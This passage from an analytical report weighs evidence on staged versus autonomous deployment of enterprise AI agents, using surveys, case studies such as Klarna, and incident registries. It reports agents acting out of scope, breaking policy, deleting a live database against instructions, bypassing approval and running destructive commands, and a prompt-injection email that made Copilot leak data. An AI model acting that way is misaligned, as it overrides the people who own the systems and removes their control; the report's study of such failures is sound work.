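Suppose that late discovery of errors depends only on whether a firm has an engineer responsible for the agent after launch. Firms without such an engineer discover an error late in 32% of cases, and firms with one in 10.8%. Suppose also that all lightly governed firms lack this engineer, as do 34% of heavily governed firms. The rate of late discovery is then 32% among lightly governed firms and 0.34 × 32% + 0.66 × 10.8%, or 18%, among heavily governed firms. These two rates match Salesforce's figures, even though governance has no effect in this example.

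The example assumed that every lightly governed firm lacked an engineer, which is the case where the hidden factor could explain the most. Under more realistic conditions, the factor would have to be stronger to explain the whole difference. If 60% of lightly governed firms and 20% of the others lacked an engineer, and lacking one tripled the chance of late discovery, this factor alone would produce a risk ratio of only 1.57. A ratio of about 1.13 would remain that governance could explain. To account for the whole difference, lacking an engineer would have to make late discovery about 4.2 times as likely.

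Firm size is one possible explanation. A small firm may lack audit logs and staff with time to read them. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, against 22% from smaller ones. Agent use therefore varies with firm size, but the ratio of 1.8 is well below 2.95 and doesn't measure governance directly.

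Regulation is another possible explanation. A bank may keep detailed records because the law requires them, and it already employs people who investigate wrong payments. It might catch an agent's errors early regardless of what it spent on AI governance. But mistakes in regulated work are more often serious, which would raise the number of consequential errors among heavily governed firms and hide some of the benefit of governance. Regulation doesn't obviously explain the slower returns either, since financial services had one of the five fastest returns of any industry in the Salesforce survey, at 7.2 months.

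The type of task could matter more than either. A customer who gets a wrong answer from an agent may complain within the hour, but an invoice the agent miscodes may go unnoticed until the accounts fail to balance. If firms governed back-office agents lightly because the work looks harmless, they would discover more errors late.

None of these factors clearly reaches threefold strength on both sides, but they can act together. Suppose every lightly governed firm is small and uses its agent for back-office work, while half of the heavily governed firms are small and half, independently, have back-office agents. Suppose also that each feature doubles the chance of late discovery from a base of 8%. The lightly governed firms then have a rate of 8% × 2 × 2 = 32%, and the heavily governed firms average 8% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 18%. If firms divide this neatly, two twofold differences are enough to reproduce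 the result.

The risk ratio is also uncertain because of chance. Salesforce's release gives no group sizes, but if about 600 deployers were split evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.33 to 2.38. The E-value at the lower end is about 2, so the link between governance and earlier discovery is moderately resistant to confounding. The link is worth studying further, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how much harm governance prevents.

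### When the error comes first

The E-value doesn't cover reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Firms often tighten oversight because something went wrong. Suppose that firms without an incident reach a positive return in 7.2 months, while firms with one take 11.4 months because they must repair the damage. The firms that had an incident then install more controls. If they make up half of the heavily governed firms, that group averages 9.3 months, even though governance slowed none of them down.

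For late discovery, the same process would make the survey understate any benefit of governance. A lightly governed firm might learn from a customer that its agent has been paying the wrong people, and then buy a monitoring system. By the time of the survey it would count as heavily governed, so its late discovery would be included in the 18%. Without such firms, the gap between the groups would be wider than Salesforce reported.

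Detection bias has a similar effect in surveys that ask about problems in general. If two companies' agents each make 100 errors, and one company notices 80 while the other notices 20, the more watchful company appears to have four times as many. This may explain why Gillespie found that 49% of executives whose organisations had experienced AI-related problems said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of those whose organisations had not.

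Gillespie offers two explanations. Overworked reviewers may approve output without properly checking it, so heavy oversight causes failures, or companies that watch AI closely may notice more problems. A third possible explanation is reverse causation, in which the problems came first and led to new rules that executives now find excessive. The survey results can't show which explanation is right. The survey also asked whether oversight was excessive, and the answer depends on an executive's patience as well as the amount of oversight.

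Its categories are still closer to a scale of autonomy than Salesforce's. Besides the 15% with full autonomy, 30% of executives said people step in only for high-stakes actions, 29% said people approve most actions, and 26% said people approve every action they can feasibly review. Gillespie says the last group isn't "getting better output" than the group that reviews only high-stakes work, but gives no error rates for either.

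### The interests of the sellers

Salesforce earns money when companies buy agents, and its executive Joe Inzerillo advises firms not to "overbuild" guardrails so much that they kill innovation. The finding that lighter governance pays off sooner fits that advice. But Salesforce also sells data and oversight tools, and its companion article moves from the value of early escalation rules to "the case for Agentforce", its own agent product. So Salesforce has a commercial interest in both sides of the trade-off, fast deployment and paid controls.

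Salesforce describes the survey as double-blind, which in market research usually means that respondents don't know who the sponsor is and the sponsor doesn't know who responded. This discourages flattery, but the sponsor can still choose which results to publish and where to draw the line between light and heavy governance. Publishing the 32% figure counts in Salesforce's favour, because a company that only wanted to hurry its customers could have left it out.

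### Other surveys

*The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries. It identified 109 "high performers", respondents who attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and reported significant value from it. Of these, 65% said their organisation had defined when people must check a model's output, compared with 23% of 1,643 other respondents. This is evidence that profitable use of AI is correlated with planned human checking. It cannot be used to compare deployment paths, because a firm can define its checks under an approval model, an escalation model or any stage between them.

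It is also unclear whether the checking produced the profit. Every management practice in the survey, including having a product organisation that works in short cycles, correlated with value from AI. A common cause, such as money, ambition or the respondent's general enthusiasm, is therefore a likely explanation.

The high performers also reported more negative consequences than others. Sukharevsky suggests that they use AI in critical work that needs "sensitive monitoring". They had also deployed twice as many uses of AI, which could explain the difference by itself. If each use has a 10% chance of going wrong in a year, a firm with five uses has a 41% chance of at least one bad outcome, and a firm with ten has a 65% chance.

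Two surveys specifically covered agents that broke rules. In one, the Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells an AI platform. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 31% had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. In the UK, 53% had. The British group may be small, since an earlier poll in the same series, Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*, had 75 British respondents out of 600. If this poll had a similar number, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, and the UK figure would still be above the overall one. The survey compares countries but doesn't show how their firms introduced the agents.

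The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 29% had seen measurable effects from such behaviour and another 35.6% had caught a near miss before any material harm. More than half of the firms whose agents acted out of scope therefore stopped them in time. The published figures don't relate these outcomes to how much autonomy each agent had, which limits their value as evidence here. As TechInformed notes, the sample also included organisations that were only evaluating agents. These had less opportunity for a serious failure.

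The rates differ widely between surveys, largely because the questions do:

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, in Mascellino | 202 | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| EMA, in Mascellino | 202 | It did so with measurable effects | 29% |
| Dataiku, in The News International | 685 | An agent broke policy and affected the business or customers | 31% |
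| Zapier, in Gillespie | 518 | Using AI without human review had negative consequences | 38% |
| McKinsey, in Singla and colleagues | 1,753 | AI of any kind had at least one negative consequence | 51% |

EMA's and Dataiku's figures are similar when both count only cases with an actual effect. None of the five rates has a comparable rate for firms that deployed AI the other way. Zapier's 38% comes closest in wording, but the same executives weren't asked how often AI had caused trouble with human review in place.

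VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let AI agents make changes to live systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working to allow it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% a month earlier, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

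The fall may reflect differences between the two samples rather than companies returning to supervision after bad experiences. VentureBeat drew its July and August samples separately from readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the two may not include any of the same companies, and the August survey had only 140 respondents. A change in the respondents' seniority doesn't explain the fall, because the figure also fell among people with the final say over AI purchases, from 88% to 61%.

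A less prominent result in the same survey is more relevant to staging. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% said that in the past year an agent or other language-model feature that had passed internal tests caused a failure that reached customers. An organisation that relied only on such tests to decide which systems to promote to the next stage would have promoted these. The result doesn't show whether a limited trial with real customers would have exposed the faults, or how many other systems passed the tests and worked well.

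### Where the claim that phased rollouts "outperform" comes from

Websites that advise companies on AI often treat it as established that staged deployment is better. StackAI's *The Case for Iterative AI in the Enterprise* says that staged rollouts "consistently outperform big-bang implementations", but cites no study for this. It relies on the company's own experience and two typical projects, one in technical support and one in financial research.

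The technical-support project shows a plausible way that a small first stage could speed up repairs. The team starts with an agent that answers questions on a single topic, such as remote access, and may be right only 60 to 70% of the time. Because the agent draws on a small set of documents, the team can trace each wrong answer to a missing document, a failed search or a bad instruction. The project includes no comparison with teams that started on a larger scale.

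CallSphere, which sells AI voice agents, attributes the figures in its *Enterprise AI Agent ROI Study* to a March 2026 study by the consultancy Bain & Company, which covered 1,247 deployments. CallSphere reports that 18% of the deployments failed to earn a positive return within a year, and that excessive scope contributed to 48% of those failures. It describes firms that began with complex tasks as "significantly more likely to fail" than those that began with simple tasks and expanded.

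CallSphere's account is the only source here that attributes this finding to Bain, and it doesn't give the two failure rates needed for the comparison. The 48% figure can't replace them, because if 48% of the successful projects had also begun with complex tasks, complexity would have made no difference to failure. The study reportedly included only deployments that had run for at least six months, so it would have missed an ambitious project that failed in its second month and a cautious pilot that never went further.

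Other sources make similar claims with even less detail. MEO Advisors refers to "disproportionately high failure rates" for AI systems that companies introduce all at once, and Daily AI Bites' *The Agentic AI ROI Reality Check* reports "dramatically higher failure rates" for organisations that skip phases. Neither supports this with a number or a named study. Writing for Oliver Wyman, Boileau and colleagues estimate the difference between disciplined and rushed adoption at up to 10 to 15% of the relevant costs each year. They don't explain how they calculated this, and their disciplined approach includes redesigned processes, cost tracking and a better software platform as well as a small start.

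Beam AI, which also sells agents, gives the most precise figure, that teams of people and AI "outperform autonomous agents by 68.7%". Even if this is correct, it compares ways of working, not ways of introducing a system. It would be a reason to keep people in the work permanently instead of withdrawing them in stages.

None of these claims is known to rest on a published comparison of failure rates under staged deployment and full autonomy from the start. The claims may still be right, since people who install agents for a living see many projects and may notice real patterns. But these people also sell the phased programmes they recommend and have little reason to publicise a customer who skipped the phases and did well.

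## Productivity gains in collections of successful cases

If autonomy makes an AI system more productive, a company that keeps the system under supervision loses some of that gain, which is a drawback to weigh against any harm that staging prevents. The main evidence that more autonomous systems are more productive comes from *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in April 2026, for which Pereira and colleagues studied 51 deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries. They aren't selling a phased programme, although one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, co-founded a company that measures the benefits of AI.

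Each deployment had to be live and stable in real work, and teams had to have relied on it for at least three months. It also needed a quantified benefit, and the organisation had to be able to extend it or copy it elsewhere. The researchers held at least one structured 60-minute interview per company with executives or project leaders, and added internal metrics and project documents where companies supplied them. The outcomes are still mostly self-reported, often by the people who led the projects.

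### The headline figures

Pereira and colleagues sorted the cases in two ways, first by how people oversaw the system and then by how much it did alone.

| Group | What people do | Median productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Review exceptions, or a sample of at most 20% | 71% |
| Approval | Approve every output | 30% |
| Agentic | Nothing during the task, which the AI completes end to end | 71% |
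| High automation | Review exceptions or final outputs | 40% |
| Human-in-loop | Work with the AI, or approve each output | 22% |

Agentic systems made up a fifth of the sample, or about ten cases, so replacing a few of the companies could have changed the median for these systems a great deal.

The groups are also hard to tell apart. Escalation and high automation are defined almost identically, since in both the AI handles about 80% or more of the work alone, yet their medians are 71% and 40%. That 31-point gap is three-quarters as large as the gap between escalation and approval, and it may be partly due to the agentic systems in the escalation group.

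The study lists approval as the typical model for field service, but also reports that field service had the highest agentic gains. The only organisation in the sample that used AI for field service makes solid-state drives. When a customer reports a fault, its agents collect technical data from five or six separate stores, which used to take more than 40 hours and now takes less than one. The agents collect the data autonomously, but an engineer makes the diagnosis, so whether the system counts as autonomous depends on which part of the job is considered.

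### What counts as a gain

The percentages also measure different things. An insurance firm finished a software project in 600 hours after it had been quoted at 5,000, so the 88% saving is relative to an estimate. A financial-services company cut the time to launch a marketing campaign from seven weeks to six hours, but this is elapsed time, not hours of work. At a construction-services company, the 30% gain is a projection over three to five years.

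Two accurate figures can mislead if one measures time saved and the other measures increased output. A system that saves 71% of the hours lets the same staff do about 3.4 times as much work, while one that raises output per hour by 71% saves only 42% of the hours.

A productivity gain can also hide errors. A logistics company that receives more than 100,000 invoices a year used a system that is 85% accurate to cut the staff who process them from seven to two. If that means 15 invoices in 100 go wrong, more than 15,000 a year need correcting. The company's president told the developers that "80% is perfect for us", but the repair shops and customers affected by the errors might have wanted higher accuracy.

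Customer support has a similar problem. One technology company reported that its AI deflected 82% of support tickets, meaning that they never reached an employee. It also reported a resolution rate of 71%, which the study's list of indicators defines as the share of deflected tickets that the AI solved. If the company used the term in that sense, then of every 100 tickets, the AI solved 58, employees received 18, and 24 were neither solved nor passed to an employee, though these 24 would still count towards the saving in labour.

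A regional supermarket chain gives better evidence for autonomy because it measured results as well as effort. After an AI system took over purchasing from a human buyer, waste fell by 40% and stockouts by 80%. The buyer may have made more mistakes than the system, in which case a long supervised stage would have done harm. But the chain didn't try the same forecasts with the buyer approving each order, so the improvement could have come mostly from the forecasts rather than the autonomy.

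### The failures that never entered the sample

The 51 cases include no agent that a company abandoned, and such failures may be common. Pereira and colleagues cite a 2025 study from MIT's NANDA initiative, which concluded that 95% of generative AI pilots have no measurable financial impact.

Leaving out failures can reverse the ranking of deployment models by productivity. Suppose 100 shops run a refund agent under the escalation model and another 100 run one under the approval model. When an agent fails, productivity drops because employees must undo its work, and it drops further if nobody checked the payments first.

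| Model | Agents that work | Agents that fail | Average gain, successes only | Average gain, all shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 40, at +70% | 60, at −40% | +70% | +4% |
| Approval | 90, at +30% | 10, at −10% | +30% | +26% |

A researcher who visits only the successes finds escalation 40 points ahead, but across all the shops approval is 22 points ahead. With these gains and losses, escalation would be the better choice only if more than 60% of its agents worked, and a researcher can't learn the actual percentage from the successes alone.

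The same filter raises the average more for whichever kind of system has more variable results. Suppose two kinds of system each have an average gain of 20%, with gains spread evenly between 10% and 30% for the first and between −40% and +80% for the second. If only systems with a positive gain enter the sample, the first kind still averages 20%, but the second now averages 40%. Pereira and colleagues found that agentic gains varied more widely than the others, so part of the agentic advantage may be due to this filter.

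### Different work under different oversight

The study's breakdown by function shows how closely oversight is correlated with the type of work. The last column is a count from its list of participating organisations.

| Function | Typical model | Average gain | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% | 4 |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% | 8 |
| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% | 1 |
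| Field service | Approval | 80% | 1 |
| Clinical documentation | Approval | 66% | 1 |
| Coding | Collaboration | 54% | 4 |

The study's headline comparison of oversight models is also a comparison of types of work, because no function appears under two models. If repetitive inquiries gained 71% and contract drafting gained 30% however people oversaw them, and companies used escalation for the inquiries and approval for the contracts, the result would be exactly the study's two medians. Comparing only field service with claims processing has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It would suggest that approval beats escalation by 30 points, but the two companies do unrelated work.

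The type of work matters a lot. The median gain under approval is 30%, but field service gained 80% under the same model. That 50-point gap is wider than the 41-point gap between approval and escalation.

Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the "selection bias toward positive outcomes". The agentic successes they describe had high volumes, clear criteria for success and errors that people could correct later. Autonomy also does least harm under these conditions. Selection may similarly affect comparisons when individuals choose their own level of oversight. People who use the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may produce more partly because their work is better suited to it.

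Some of the gap is probably real, though, because checking outputs takes time. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and three minutes to check, checking every output can save at most 70% of the time, while checking one in five could save 94%.

But the study compares lasting arrangements, not a temporary supervised stage. The reading most favourable to autonomy is that oversight caused the whole difference between 30% and 71%. Even then, a company that approved every output for three months and then moved to escalation would average a gain of about 61% over the first year instead of 71%, and would lose nothing after that. The figures are therefore a much stronger argument against permanent approval than against a short supervised stage.

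### Did starting small help?

The study also reports that 73% of the implementations deliberately started small and 61% followed at least one failed AI project. It has no matching figures for projects that failed, so neither percentage shows that starting small worked, though both seem to favour staging.

Let *q* be the share of all AI projects, successful or not, that start small. If 73% of the successes started small and 27% did not, then

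success rate of small starts ÷ success rate of other starts = (0.73 ÷ 0.27) × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

The two success rates are equal when *q*, the share of all projects that start small, is 73%. If half of all projects start small, those projects succeed 2.7 times as often as the others. If 90% do, they succeed less than a third as often as the others. Pilots are so common that *q* could well be high. An executive at a food-delivery company in the study said that "probably 90% of the pilots and tests fail". Starting small may still make sense there, since a failed pilot usually does little damage, but nobody measured the damage those failures did to the company or its customers.

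The 61% figure is just as hard to interpret, because it could arise whether or not companies learn from failure. If they do learn, that would support beginning with a cheap attempt. But suppose they learn nothing, every attempt has a 39% chance of success, and they keep trying until something works. Then 39% of the eventual successes would come at the first attempt and the other 61% would come after at least one failure.

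The earlier failures may have had causes other than starting too big. At a translation company, the first attempt to use AI in recruiting failed because the team hadn't accounted for bias in the screening and hadn't fixed the recruitment process. On the second attempt, with the chief executive in charge, screening time per role fell from three hours to three minutes. The results cover only the second attempt, so they leave out any applicants whom the first system treated unfairly.

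A smaller collection of leading adopters, *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), includes both broad and narrow starts. A Salesforce executive explains that the company had to cut back from hundreds of internal agents to a few because "we chased too much all at once". The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with agents for one line of product, which processed about $500 million of invoices over six months, and now plans to extend them to other lines. Salesforce's experience seems to favor starting small, although its broad start did not keep it out of the collection.

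### Klarna's first month and the two years after it

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has a mixed record with its customer-service AI. Commentators often treat it as a warning against moving too fast because the company made unusually bold claims for the AI and later hired people again.

On 27 February 2024, one month after launching its AI assistant globally, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all customer-service chats. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers settled their requests in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to raise the year's profit by $40 million. The announcement mentions no supervised stage, but customers could still choose a live agent,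 so this was a very wide launch of something close to the escalation model.

The last two claims are estimates. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each about 3,300 a month. At 11 minutes each, those would take some 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month. The figure of 700 can be right only if agents handled several chats at once or if many of the AI's conversations needed little work. The result still became a model for others. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* credits the assistant with better results than the earlier "human-only system" and draws lessons from it for founders.

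In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. The new scheme had only two freelance agents at that point, and a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". Another spokesperson told CX Dive (2025) that the AI still handled two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. One aim of the recruitment was to replace outsourced workers, so it partly moved work from one group of people to another.

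That spokesperson also said that response times had improved by 82% and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Both figures match the February 2024 announcement (a drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%), so they may not be new measurements.

Klarna has also said that consumer satisfaction did not drop after the launch, which is hard to reconcile with "lower quality". One possible explanation is that the AI and the employees answered different questions. Suppose that two-thirds of inquiries are simple, and that human agents used to score 90 on these and 75 on the difficult ones, for an average of 85. The AI then takes the simple inquiries and scores 75, while people keep the difficult ones and still score 75. The AI now scores the same as the human agents, but average satisfaction has fallen by ten points. This would explain the claim of parity, though not the claim that satisfaction held steady.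 Neither claim is based on comparing the AI with human agents on the same kind of inquiry.

By November 2025, Siemiatkowski estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) noted that quarterly spending on customer service and operations had still risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year. That is a 19% increase, but the number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost knowledge of the company when it laid off representatives. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) still credited AI with much of its progress and reported 49% fewer employees than three years earlier.

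Klarna's assistant would probably have met Pereira and colleagues' four criteria by May 2024, when it had been in use for three months and had many quantified benefits. A researcher who called at that point would have recorded a success, a year before the chief executive spoke of lower quality. A three-month minimum excludes systems that fail quickly, but not those whose problems take longer to emerge.

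Whether a staged launch would have helped is less clear. Generic answers are frequent enough that even a trial of 2,000 chats should have exposed them. But if Klarna had judged the trial mainly on cost, as Siemiatkowski says it judged the assistant, the system would have passed. Either way, the loss of experienced staff would have come after the trial.

Klarna's latest launch, in November 2026, was narrower. The new assistant shops, handles returns and makes bookings. According to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026), only a few early users have access so far, and Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waitlist for others. Klarna may have learned from its experience in 2024, or it may be more careful with an assistant that spends its customers' money.

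## What incident records show about more and less autonomous systems

Incident databases record failures and leave out systems that caused no trouble, the opposite gap from collections of successful deployments. In one recent incident registry, the share of records with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy. But that rise closely follows differences in how the events became public, so it is weak evidence about which systems are more dangerous.

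### How an event becomes a record

Contributors submit news articles, court filings and other reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that instead uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. Part of the gap arises because the OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a month later can cause one event to be counted as two incidents.

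Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, and somebody must recognise that AI played a part in it. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If each filter passed half of the harms that reached it, only 1 in 64 would be included.

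Incident databases capture some harms much more readily than others. They will probably record a shocking answer from a famous American chatbot but miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce a single reportable event. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) estimates that, even among events that reach the news, contributors submit only a very small fraction to the AI Incident Database (AIID).

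The AIID's rules also make successful supervision hard to see. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm if something independent of the system prevented the damage, but usually not if a built-in safeguard did. It defines a system broadly enough to include its human operators and the company's workflow. So if an employee corrects a wrongful refusal in the refund agent's draft, the database would probably record nothing. More than a third of the firms in EMA's survey had caught an agent before it did material harm, and few of those cases would become public.

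### The missing denominator

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded.

To compare the safety of two kinds of system, we need the harm per use. The database supplies only the left-hand side.

Suppose approval-gated agents decide 1 million refunds and autonomous agents decide 50 million, and a database contains 10 incidents from the first group and 100 from the second. The autonomous agents have ten times as many incidents but only 2 per million refunds, compared with 10 per million for the approval-gated agents. Even this comparison assumes that harms from both groups are equally likely to enter the database. Raw counts are a particular problem for evaluating staging, because a staged system handles fewer cases at first and so would produce fewer records than a fully autonomous one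 even if it did just as much harm per case.

Incident counts can rise while the rate of harm per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the US sought support. The AIID had 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of conversations with such responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the estimated number in which users sought this support rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

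Driverless cars allow a more direct test, because California requires companies to report every collision and the miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory reports with the AIID's monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was 0.12, so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Over the years with mileage data, the AIID's count stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

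Aviation has collected voluntary incident reports since 1976, but the US regulator, the FAA, still advises against using them to determine distributions or trends in general, and recommends them for identifying hazards instead. AI incident databases are also hard to interpret because public interest in the technology keeps changing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that media attention raises the number of reported incidents, while routine use may lower it. Autonomous agents could therefore look worse than familiar assistants for some years simply because their failures get more media attention.

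### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases seldom record how much autonomy a system had. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue that does, described in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and existing databases, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026, each with a supporting quotation.

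The incident registry separates actual harm from weaknesses that have only been demonstrated. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything, which counts as actual harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

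In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. The share was 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These are shares of published records, and the registry contains several very different kinds of record, so the figures do not establish that removing human approval makes harm almost seven times as likely. Each cell below gives the number of records with realised harm out of the total.

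| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world attack or attempt | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
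| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

The first two rows contain real-world events, and at every level of autonomy most of these involved harm: 6 of 7 for assistants, 2 of 2 for approval-gated systems, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. The next two rows contain weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed, and only 3 of these 242 records involved realised harm.

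The main difference between autonomy levels is the mix of records. Real-world events make up 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for approval-gated systems, 31% for semi-autonomous systems and 56% for fully autonomous ones. These figures almost match the shares of records with realised harm.

The share of incident records that involve realised harm depends heavily on who publishes them. Across all 336 records it is 24%, but 75 of them came from one independent security-research site, and none of those involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, even though the agents are no more dangerous. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

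Kumar and colleagues label each system by how independently it acted during the event, so the registry, like the company surveys, doesn't show whether the system was given its autonomy in stages or from the start.

### Standardising the shares

Standardisation is a way to compare groups that have different mixtures of event types. It uses each group's own harm rate for each type to calculate what the group's overall rate would be if all the groups had the same mixture.

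For the 336 records, we can use their overall mixture: 16.7% real-world attacks, 11.3% safety failures, 48.8% responsible disclosures and 23.2% research demonstrations. The harm rates of the fully autonomous group for these four types are 100%, 81%, 5% and 17%. Its standardised share is therefore

0.167 × 100% + 0.113 × 81% + 0.488 × 5% + 0.232 × 17% ≈ 32%.

The same calculation gives 23% for assistants, 28% for approval-gated systems and 22% for semi-autonomous ones. The gap between fully autonomous and approval-gated systems shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4.

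Kumar and colleagues standardised the shares for the full catalogue of 487 records, which also includes autonomous physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI's output. The steep gradient again almost disappeared, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. All four figures are higher than those for the 336 records, partly because real-world events make up 41% of the full catalogue, compared with 28% of the smaller group.

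There is too little data to conclude that autonomy makes no difference. The approval-gated figure of 28% depends on only two real-world events, one attack and one safety failure. If the attack had failed, the figure would have been 11%. One harmful attack out of one is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

Standardisation may remove the effect we are looking for, and more records would not solve this. If autonomy causes more accidents, the registry will contain more real-world events involving autonomous systems. Standardisation treats this increase as a difference in the mix of events and removes it.

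Suppose 1,000 companies use approval-gated agents and 2 of them have a harmful accident, while another 1,000 use autonomous agents and 20 of them do. Researchers also publish 23 harmless demonstrations for each kind of agent. A registry of these accidents and demonstrations would show harm in 2 of 25 records (8%) for approval-gated agents and in 20 of 43 (47%) for autonomous ones. Standardising the mix of accidents and demonstrations would make the two shares equal, because every accident is harmful and no demonstration is, even though companies using autonomous agents had harmful accidents at ten times the rate.

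Now suppose that 10,000 companies use the autonomous agents, and everything else stays the same. Both kinds now have an accident rate of 2 in 1,000, but the registry contains the same records. Nobody could tell the two situations apart without knowing how many companies use each kind of agent. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that their data don't identify an effect of autonomy, and they describe their comparison within types of event as descriptive rather than causal.

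### Who gets the blame in the records

The registry's coding rules may make the original gradient steeper. The label reflects the highest level of independence in the event, so an agent that bypassed its approval step would probably count as semi-autonomous. A failure of supervision would then be counted among the incidents involving less supervised systems.

The other rule excludes from the 336 records any case in which a person acted on an AI's output, even though systems with little autonomy often do harm this way. The full catalogue has 36 such records, 31 of which involved realised harm. If all 36 concerned generative assistants, adding them would raise the share of assistant records with realised harm from 8% to 32%, above the 24% for semi-autonomous systems.

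The labels are also uncertain. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second reviewer could see those labels while checking them, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't measure how often two independent coders would agree. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

The registry is more useful for deciding what a promotion rule should test. It contains 92 safety failures that no attacker caused, and 87 of them did real harm. Some agents ran destructive commands, and others published material without being asked. Kumar and colleagues compared these events with InjecAgent, a security test with 1,054 cases, and found that every case involves an attacker. A company that promoted its agent based on that test alone would learn nothing about how the agent might fail when nobody is attacking it.

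### How failures differ in form

Autonomy may affect how systems fail as well as how often. Wang and colleagues examined this in 695 documented failures from the AIID and a similar repository, AIAAIC. They classified 453 as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead. They then sorted the failures into 12 types, such as limited visibility or a failed attempt to intervene, and compared the two levels within each type.

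All 12 types occurred at both levels, but they took different forms:

| Type of failure | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error in time | A Deloitte report for the Australian government contained invented references, which an outside academic found after publication | Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check backwards, and more than 170 apps went live with the fault |
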